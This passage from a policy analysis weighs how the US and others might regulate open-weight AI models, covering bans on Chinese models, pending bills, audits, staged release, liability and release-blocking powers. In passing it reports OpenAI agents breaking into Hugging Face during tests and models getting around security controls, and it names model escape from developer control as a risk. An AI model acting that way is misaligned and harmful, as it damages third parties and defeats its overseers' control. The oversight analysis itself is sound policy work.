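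Defenders would gain three months on average, less if other open-weight developers filled the gap. Buyers would have worse open models for those three months, so chip controls also harm competition, although nobody has to give up a model they already use.

### The cost to American companies

How much a ban would cost depends on which model replaces the Chinese one. The House chairmen found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after their report. It is cheap, but Artificial Analysis rates it well below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the chairmen's finding still holds, though less strongly.

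Airbnb gives a rough idea of the sums. Suppose each of its assistant's 80,000 daily exchanges uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At the advertised prices of two American models, it would pay:

Ergo: 80,000 × ($0.005 + $0.0015) = $520 a day, or about $190,000 a year

Claude Opus 5.5: 80,000 × ($0.02 + $0.01) = $2,400 a day, or about $876,000 a year

A company of Airbnb's size could afford either. It would probably spend more on repeating its fine-tuning and tests, which the House chairmen say can take months. A small company that sells a coding tool would be worse off, because tokens may be its largest expense and its customers could move to a foreign competitor that still used Kimi. According to Huxiu's translation of the CNAS report *Red Lines*, prices for comparable Chinese and American models differ by up to 17 times.

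Among American developers, Amazon and Thinking Machines would gain most from a ban, because their closest free competitors would disappear from the US market. That could encourage more investment in American open models, which is what the September bill's supporters want. But the loss of competition would reduce the pressure on Amazon to improve Ergo or relax its licence. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers who needed more than an American open model could offer.

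A ban on Chinese models would hurt developers who build on them. A start-up that had spent two years fine-tuning Qwen would have to discard the result, since its improvements exist only as changes to Qwen's weights. A ban that covered only new models, like the restriction on DJI drones, would spare such companies that immediate loss, but their base model would become more outdated each month.

### Limits for sensitive systems

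Proposals for narrower limits start from the fact that the same defect does far more damage in some uses than in others. A backdoor in a model that summarises complaints might produce a few faulty summaries, but one in a model that writes code for a power grid's control system might let a foreign army cause a blackout.

The Airbnb figures can show where a restriction is worth its cost. Suppose that replacing a Chinese model adds $690,000 a year, and that there is a one in a thousand chance each year of someone exploiting a hidden defect in it. Nobody knows the real probability. With these numbers, replacement pays if the damage would exceed:

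$690,000 ÷ 0.001 = $690 million

A chatbot is unlikely to cause that much damage, but a grid failure could. If a company could switch to Ergo at little extra cost, the threshold would be much lower.

The chairmen's proposal covers roughly the right places, but "critical infrastructure" is broad. The US government applies the term to 16 sectors, including finance, food, information technology and commercial facilities such as hotels. A rule covering all of them would be close to a general ban. A more precise rule would restrict models based on their access, such as whether they can reach industrial controls, read classified files or change software that many others depend on.

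The hosted service and the weights also need different rules, because only the hosted service sends users' documents to a Chinese company. Regulators could ban the hosted service in all sensitive work but allow local copies for low-risk tasks if the operator limits the model's access to email and the internet.

These restrictions work only if operators know which models they are running. The chairmen's proposed labelling standard could require each supplier to name the original model, list the later changes and pass the list on to the next buyer. A false label would then be a breach of contract. Labelling takes little effort for suppliers who already know a model's history, and it would help companies quickly remove a model from any country if testers found a fault in it.

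The rule could also base the amount of inspection a model needs on its developer's nationality. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking among other things, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issue alerts. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so a first assessment published within three days could only be a warning about obvious problems. Operators of sensitive systems could wait for the full report before installing the model.

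### China's choice between openness and control

The Chinese government may decide the matter first. The House chairmen say China's cabinet, the State Council, has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

Open release suits China because many foreign companies that would refuse to send their data to a Chinese server will run Chinese weights on their own servers. It also attracts programmers, who then build tools that work best with Chinese models. The benefits to the companies that develop the models are less certain, because they are losing money and a free model earns them little unless users later pay for hosting or a better version.

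Beijing has security reasons to control Chinese models more tightly. Criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese banks as easily as Korean ones, and foreign intelligence agencies can study it for weaknesses. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access, and it could do so legally through its existing catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. It added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

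A Chinese ban on publication would be far more effective than an American ban on use, because officials could stop Chinese developers before they released the weights. It would partly address misuse by delaying attackers' access to new abilities, but it would not resolve Washington's military concerns, because the Chinese army could still use the unpublished models.

American pressure could lead China to restrict open-weight releases or to encourage them. China's commerce ministry called the removal of DeepSeek from US agencies discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" in response, as Xinhua reports in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing could retaliate by withholding new models. But if Washington shuts Chinese companies out of the US market, they will need customers elsewhere, and free weights are a good way to attract them. The ministry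 also asked the United States to use the two countries' AI dialogue, where they could at least discuss releases that endanger both.

A halt would not immediately affect countries that rely on these models, because their existing copies would still work. Over time, users who wanted newer open models would have to wait roughly three months longer for each advance, and would depend on Amazon, Mistral and a few others to keep releasing them. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier, and Ergo was about six months behind.

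If Alibaba stopped releasing model weights, local developers who build on them would have more work to do. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. It could keep improving that version or start again from an American or European model, which might perform worse in Indonesian or Thai. A government in this position can reduce the risk cheaply by storing copies of the weights it uses and keeping its own training data and tests in a form that works with any model.

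## Which duties are proportionate

Once a government has decided which models to regulate, it still has to decide what to ask of their developers. It could ask for as little as a published report, or it could forbid any release without a licence. European courts judge such choices by a test called proportionality. The EU's Court of Justice stated it in *Fedesa* (1990), when makers of veterinary medicines challenged a ban on hormones in livestock. The test has three parts:

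1. The measure must be able to achieve its aim.
2. No less restrictive measure may achieve the aim equally well.
3. The measure must not cost more than it gains.

American courts have no general proportionality test, but they apply similar tests to laws that restrict speech. Federal agencies also compare the costs and benefits of major rules.

Some duties that suit closed models fail the first part once the weights are public. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). An open-weight developer can do this only to the copies on its own servers. Derek Slater, in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), complains that many proposals assume one company controls a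 product after release. He adds that open-source developers recently persuaded California lawmakers to fix such mismatches without abandoning their safety goals. Congress could do the same by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer runs.

The third part works best if officials compare each measure with the next milder one as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm, while banning it costs $12 million and prevents $15 million. The ban prevents more harm than it costs, but it costs $10 million more than testing and prevents only $5 million more harm.

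### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the following proposals by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Status | Main duties | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July as H.R. 9925; since revised | Risk reports, safety frameworks, yearly audits | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
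| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft of December 2 | Federal safety standards, tests by government evaluators, liability | Commerce Secretary, for an unacceptably dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on December 3 | Checks by independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation; no public text by mid-September | A duty to design models to prevent catastrophes | The government, subject to a court challenge |
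| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; under revision | Checks by registered evaluators | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The original would have overridden state rules on risk reports, audits and incident reporting, including those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

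The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a government-licensed verification organisation. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argues in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that these tiers spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

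The July text does not exempt open weights, but its duty to protect weights from theft covers only those that are not public. If a developer publishes the weights of a model it previously only hosted, that can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report.

The compute threshold matters more. It is the same as in the California and New York laws, so Mistral Large 4 probably falls below it too. Ergo would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to pass it. The bill may therefore not cover two of the three leading open-weight models of autumn 2026 at all. The official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it.

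Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties, emergency powers and freedom for states to go further. A discussion draft followed on December 2, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing at this stage suits open-weight models because the developer can still withhold the weights. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. At the current pace, open-weight developers would by then have matched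 the capabilities of today's closed models several times over.

The Senate talks on the bill involve the majority leader, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities and that the negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. Like the EU's definition of systemic risk, such a rule could miss a dangerous open-weight model that is less capable than theirs.

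### Reports and tests

A published report can warn software owners about what a model can do and tell buyers about its defects, though it doesn't prevent misuse. An open-weight developer can write one as easily as a closed one can. Publishing is the cheapest duty and also the least controversial, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on having frontier developers publish their safety frameworks.

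The FRONTIER Act's reports would be more useful for open weights if the bill required a test with the model's refusals removed and a summary published before the weights. The bill requires the results of the developer's risk assessments, but these don't have to include such a test. It also lets the developer publish the report and the weights at the same moment, which gives defenders no warning. Z.ai gave them two weeks' warning when it announced GLM-5.3. A developer that has finished its tests could publish a summary ten days before the weights with almost no extra burden.

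The incident-reporting duty also needs correcting, because the July text counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If Ergo were above the compute threshold, Amazon might have to report every copy it learned of whose safeguards had been bypassed, although officials would learn nothing new from these reports. The definition should include modification only when the developer has kept the weights private.

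Mandatory testing lowers risk only if someone acts on the result, either by delaying the release or by fixing the software that the model can attack. Every covered developer can afford to test its model without refusals, which takes a week or two. Compulsory specialised training fails the second part of the proportionality test when a model is much less capable than those already public, because the cheaper testing without refusals would already have cleared it.

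In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company wants common testing and assessment methods, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting. It also wants "alignment-evaluation gates", which would require developers to check whether a model behaves as intended before deploying it.

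The common testing methods would work for open weights, since downloading a model does not change its abilities. The gates would be less effective, because users can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's list also includes monitoring for misbehaviour and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. An open-weight developer can do both only for copies on its own computers. Requiring them there would still be worthwhile, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests.

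The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that an earlier OpenAI blueprint relied on evaluation and audit methods that don't exist yet. The lack of these methods is a problem for any law that sets an absolute pass mark. A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by comparing a new model with public ones on the same tasks. The comparison shows whether the release adds any capability, even if nobody agrees on how much is too much.

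### Independent audits

An audit makes it harder for a developer to run poor tests or hide bad results. It works well for a closed model because the developer can still correct the model after a critical report. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit might not happen until eleven months after an open-weight developer published its weights. Licensed verifiers would report on the largest developers at least every six months, which is about as long as open models take to match closed ones in cyber ability. For open weights, a single outside check just before release would be more useful than either. Thinking Machines arranged four such checks for Inkling, although no law required them.

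Under the July text, verifiers would also have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the third part of the proportionality test, but they would have little evidence to go on. Even Nagle and Yue's estimates of what open models save their users vary about 70-fold, depending on the question being asked. Verifiers could more reliably judge whether the developer ran the right tests and reported them honestly.

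It isn't clear who would do these audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that no independent market for them exists yet and that the government should provide them until one develops. Private auditors might also go easy on the companies that pay them. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids making payment depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. If the reviewing agency chose the auditor and the developer paid a fixed fee, this temptation would mostly disappear.

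Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Small open-weight developers may find the few qualified auditors already busy.

### Staged release

A staged release gives officials and defenders time to find out what the model can do and fix the systems it can attack before the weights are public. Once the weights are out, the staging has no further effect. Moonshot, Mistral and Z.ai all delayed releasing their weights by two to four weeks in 2026, so open-weight developers can do this, though a start-up without enough processors to run a public service would need a partner.

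Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Beyond the Binary*, would make the degree of openness depend on evidence of safety. Applied to the kinds of access that developers already offer, their tiered approach could work like this:

- If the model adds no dangerous ability to what is already public, the developer may publish the weights at once.
- If it adds one that defenders can counter, they get access first, and the weights follow on a stated date.
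- If no defence is in sight, the public gets only a hosted service with safeguards, and vetted researchers may study the weights.
- If the safeguards on the hosted service don't work either, the developer keeps the model private.

The third level depends on keeping the weights secret. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Researchers should therefore work on the developer's computers instead of receiving a copy of the weights.

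For most models, early access for a few dozen security teams would be nearly as effective as a public preview and wouldn't require the developer to serve millions of users. Requiring a preview for every open-weight release would therefore fail the second part of the test. A preview requirement is easier to justify for a model that is ahead of public models in a dangerous ability.

### Duties on hosting platforms

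A platform such as Hugging Face can't recall a model, but it can make a dangerous version harder to find. This mainly hinders people with little skill or patience, because others will use BitTorrent or a foreign site.

A hosting platform can't test everything it hosts, but it can record which model each file comes from, compare file fingerprints with a list from the reviewer, and remove a file after a specific official notice. These duties cost little and don't burden the developer. A duty to remove anything that might be dangerous would be worse, because a company would delete thousands of harmless models to protect itself. People should be able to appeal when the platform removes their files.

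Most users run very large models on rented processors, so for these models a rule could also require cloud companies to verify large customers and to act when notified of an attack. Monitoring every prompt should need far stronger evidence of harm than verifying customers does, because monitoring would take away the privacy for which hospitals and banks choose open models, and criminals could move to a provider abroad.

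### Liability for what others do with a model

The duties above apply before or at release, whereas liability makes a developer pay for harm afterwards. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A criminal's deliberate act can break that causal link, unless the developer should have foreseen it. No court has decided how these rules apply to a frontier model whose weights are public.

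Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The proposed SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording fits an agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative better than one that breaks in on a criminal's orders, because the second agent is doing what its user intended.

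Open-source developers raised the main objection to liability during the fight over California's SB 1047. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can modify a published model, and the original developer can neither see nor prevent it.
2. If the developer must pay for harm done with modified versions, it can't limit its losses.
3. A developer that gives its weights away earns too little from them to cover such losses.
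4. Developers will therefore stop publishing weights.

The third premise is the most important. Suppose an open-weight release saves its users $100 million, causes $20 million of expected harm, and earns the developer $5 million from hosting. The net benefit to society is $85 million. But if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $15 million by publishing, so it keeps the weights private. The developer of a closed model can charge its users for more of the benefit, so it is more likely to release its model.

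This is a good argument against strict liability, under which a developer must pay even if it was careful. It is much weaker against negligence liability, because a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. Amazon and Mistral published leading models in 2026 while the law was unsettled, so the risk of a negligence claim has evidently not ended open release, though it may have discouraged other companies.

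The case for liability can be put this way:

1. The developer is the only party that can test a model before everyone has it.
2. The criminals who misuse it are often anonymous or unable to pay.
3. A developer that bears none of the harm has too little reason to test carefully or to wait.
4. It should therefore pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

The medical device study gives the third premise some support, since Rogers attributed a large fall in hospitalisations to manufacturers' greater exposure to lawsuits. But a victim must find out which model the attacker used before suing its developer, and CrowdStrike identified the model in the South Korean case only because the attacker was careless. Even a victim who won in court would recover little from a bankrupt start-up or a Beijing company with no American assets. Liability is therefore a useful addition to testing but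 a poor replacement for it.

The law also has to divide responsibility between the developer and whoever modified the model, and could sensibly do so according to what the modification did. A developer should expect people to remove the model's refusals and should test for that, but if somebody spends millions on teaching the model to write exploits, the new ability is mostly their doing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, makes a company liable as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It compensates people for harm caused by defects, so it would do more for the users of a faulty model than for the victims of someone who used a model to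 hack a bank.

A safe harbour, such as the one the Manhattan Institute proposed, would give developers more certainty, but its value depends on its conditions. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products without requiring any safety tests in return. An AI developer could instead earn protection by testing a version of its model with refusals removed, reporting the results honestly to the reviewer and observing any delay the reviewer set. It would lose that protection if it hid a bad result.

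A voluntary safe harbour would attract large developers more than small ones. Suppose qualifying costs $2 million, and a release again carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion claim. A company the size of Amazon would gain $8 million on average by qualifying, while a start-up with assets of $50 million would save $1.5 million on average by skipping the tests, because it can lose no more than its assets. The government could fix this by paying for the basic tests or making them compulsory.

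Shielding a careful developer from liability also leaves victims uncompensated if its model does serious harm. Congress could instead cap liability at a sum the developer can insure. The FRONTIER Act protects the wrong party. It gives careful developers no protection but makes licensed verifiers immune from nearly all claims over the models they assess, except those for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

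### Power to block a release

An order against publication can prevent misuse that no later measure could stop. It is also the measure most likely to deprive the public of a useful model by mistake, so the conditions and procedure for issuing one matter a great deal.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets out a procedure for restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must disclose the evidence and justify the order. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings. A federal court can review it. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government restricted Fable and Mythos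 in June 2026. The bill would also prevent federal officials from restricting a model over such a risk in any other way, including through export controls.

One provisional order followed by one final order could together last up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is within the four to seven months that open models typically take to catch up in cyber ability, so the length is reasonable for a first order.

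The condition for issuing an order suits open weights less well. The Secretary must find a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft uses similar figures and requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the model (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026).

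Waiting for an imminent danger makes sense for a closed model, because the developer can switch it off when the danger appears. For an open-weight model, the last useful time to act is before publication, when any attack may still be months away. By the time an attack is imminent, criminals will already have copies. A better test would be whether publication is likely to cause serious harm before defenders can prepare. The test should also include the total damage from many small attacks, which the FRONTIER Act and the state laws leave out.

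Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the company's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. After such criticism, Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Masnick instead accuses the company of opposing a ban on open weights while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. A high threshold for blocking a release offers some protection against that. But if a court treated the removal of refusals as a foreseeable risk in itself, every capable open-weight model could meet even a high threshold.

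The FRONTIER Act is unclear about marginal risk. It covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", which suggests that a model offering no more help than Kimi K3.1 Pro could not be subject to an order. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A court could read this to mean that help from existing open-weight models doesn't count as publicly available. Congress should state plainly that such help does count.

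An order issued after publication would achieve little, because people unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The July text extends orders to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. That last group might include a platform that distributes the files for the developer.

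In most cases, temporarily delaying a model's release would protect the public just as well as blocking it indefinitely. The power to delay a release should therefore apply only to a model that exceeds publicly available models in a dangerous ability, and any order should end when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to publish a covered model and may not publish if it gets no answer. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as this kind of system. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the Act on December 3.

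Licensing prevents the same misuse as a power to block, but it also holds up harmless models. Suppose that 3 of the 30 leading open-weight releases in a year are dangerous, and that a month's delay costs $10 million per model. If each licence takes a month, the 27 harmless models lose:

27 × $10 million = $270 million a year

A ten-day check that found the same three dangerous models would cost the other developers a third as much, or $90 million, and less if developers filed before they were ready to publish. Licensing therefore fails the second part of the test as long as a quick check can find the dangerous models. Licensing would be easier to defend if tests often missed an ability that could kill thousands of people, because officials then couldn't reliably pick out the models that needed a longer review. Even then, it wouldn't stop a developer in another country from publishing.

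### Two models near a danger line

Suppose two American developers each plan to publish a model. The reviewer tests both on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, with refusals removed, and sets the danger line at full control of the target in ten tasks. Model A gains full control in eight tasks and model B in twelve, while the best public open-weight model does so in seven. These scores are invented but are in a realistic range, since Kimi K3 gained full control in none and the strongest closed models of July 2026 averaged 20.

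A single run can't reliably separate the two. If the tasks are independent and a model succeeds at about a quarter of them, chance alone typically moves its score by:

√(41 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 2.8 tasks

Both models are within that distance of the line, so both go into the second phase of the review. The reviewer repeats the test ten times, which reduces the typical error in the average to about 0.9 tasks (2.8 ÷ √10). The averages stay at eight and twelve, and specialised training adds little to either. The same rules now lead to different results:

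| Measure | Model A (8 tasks) | Model B (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Ten days before the weights | The same, with an early warning to software makers |
| Testing and outside check | Full review, finished by day 30 | Full review, finished by day 30 |
| Staged release | None | Hosted service and access for defenders, with the weights 60 days later |
| Platforms | Record the model's origin | The same, and remove any leaked copy on notice |
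| Liability | Safe harbour if the filing was honest | Safe harbour if it was honest and the developer waits |
| Power to block | Doesn't apply | Enforces the 60 days if the developer refuses to wait |
| Licence | None | None |

The third part of the proportionality test justifies the difference. Suppose publishing B would add $15 million of harm a month until defenders had fixed the flaws it can exploit, and publishing A would add $1 million a month. Delaying either model for two months would cost $20 million. If defenders used the time well, the delay would prevent $30 million of harm from B but only $2 million from A. If another developer published a model equal to B after three weeks, the delay would end then.

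The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead sort these models by training compute. If each took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the bill would cover neither. At 2 × 10²⁶ operations each, both developers would have to publish reports, but the Secretary could hold back B only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

If B's lead were in biology, where defences take much longer to prepare, the delay would be open-ended, in effect a ban on publication. The reviewer should then need stronger evidence than written tests, such as a controlled study of whether the model helps novices with harmless laboratory work. The developer could still sell access to a hosted version and let vetted researchers study the weights on its own computers. It should also be able to reopen the decision whenever another open-weight model catches up or the developer finds a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.
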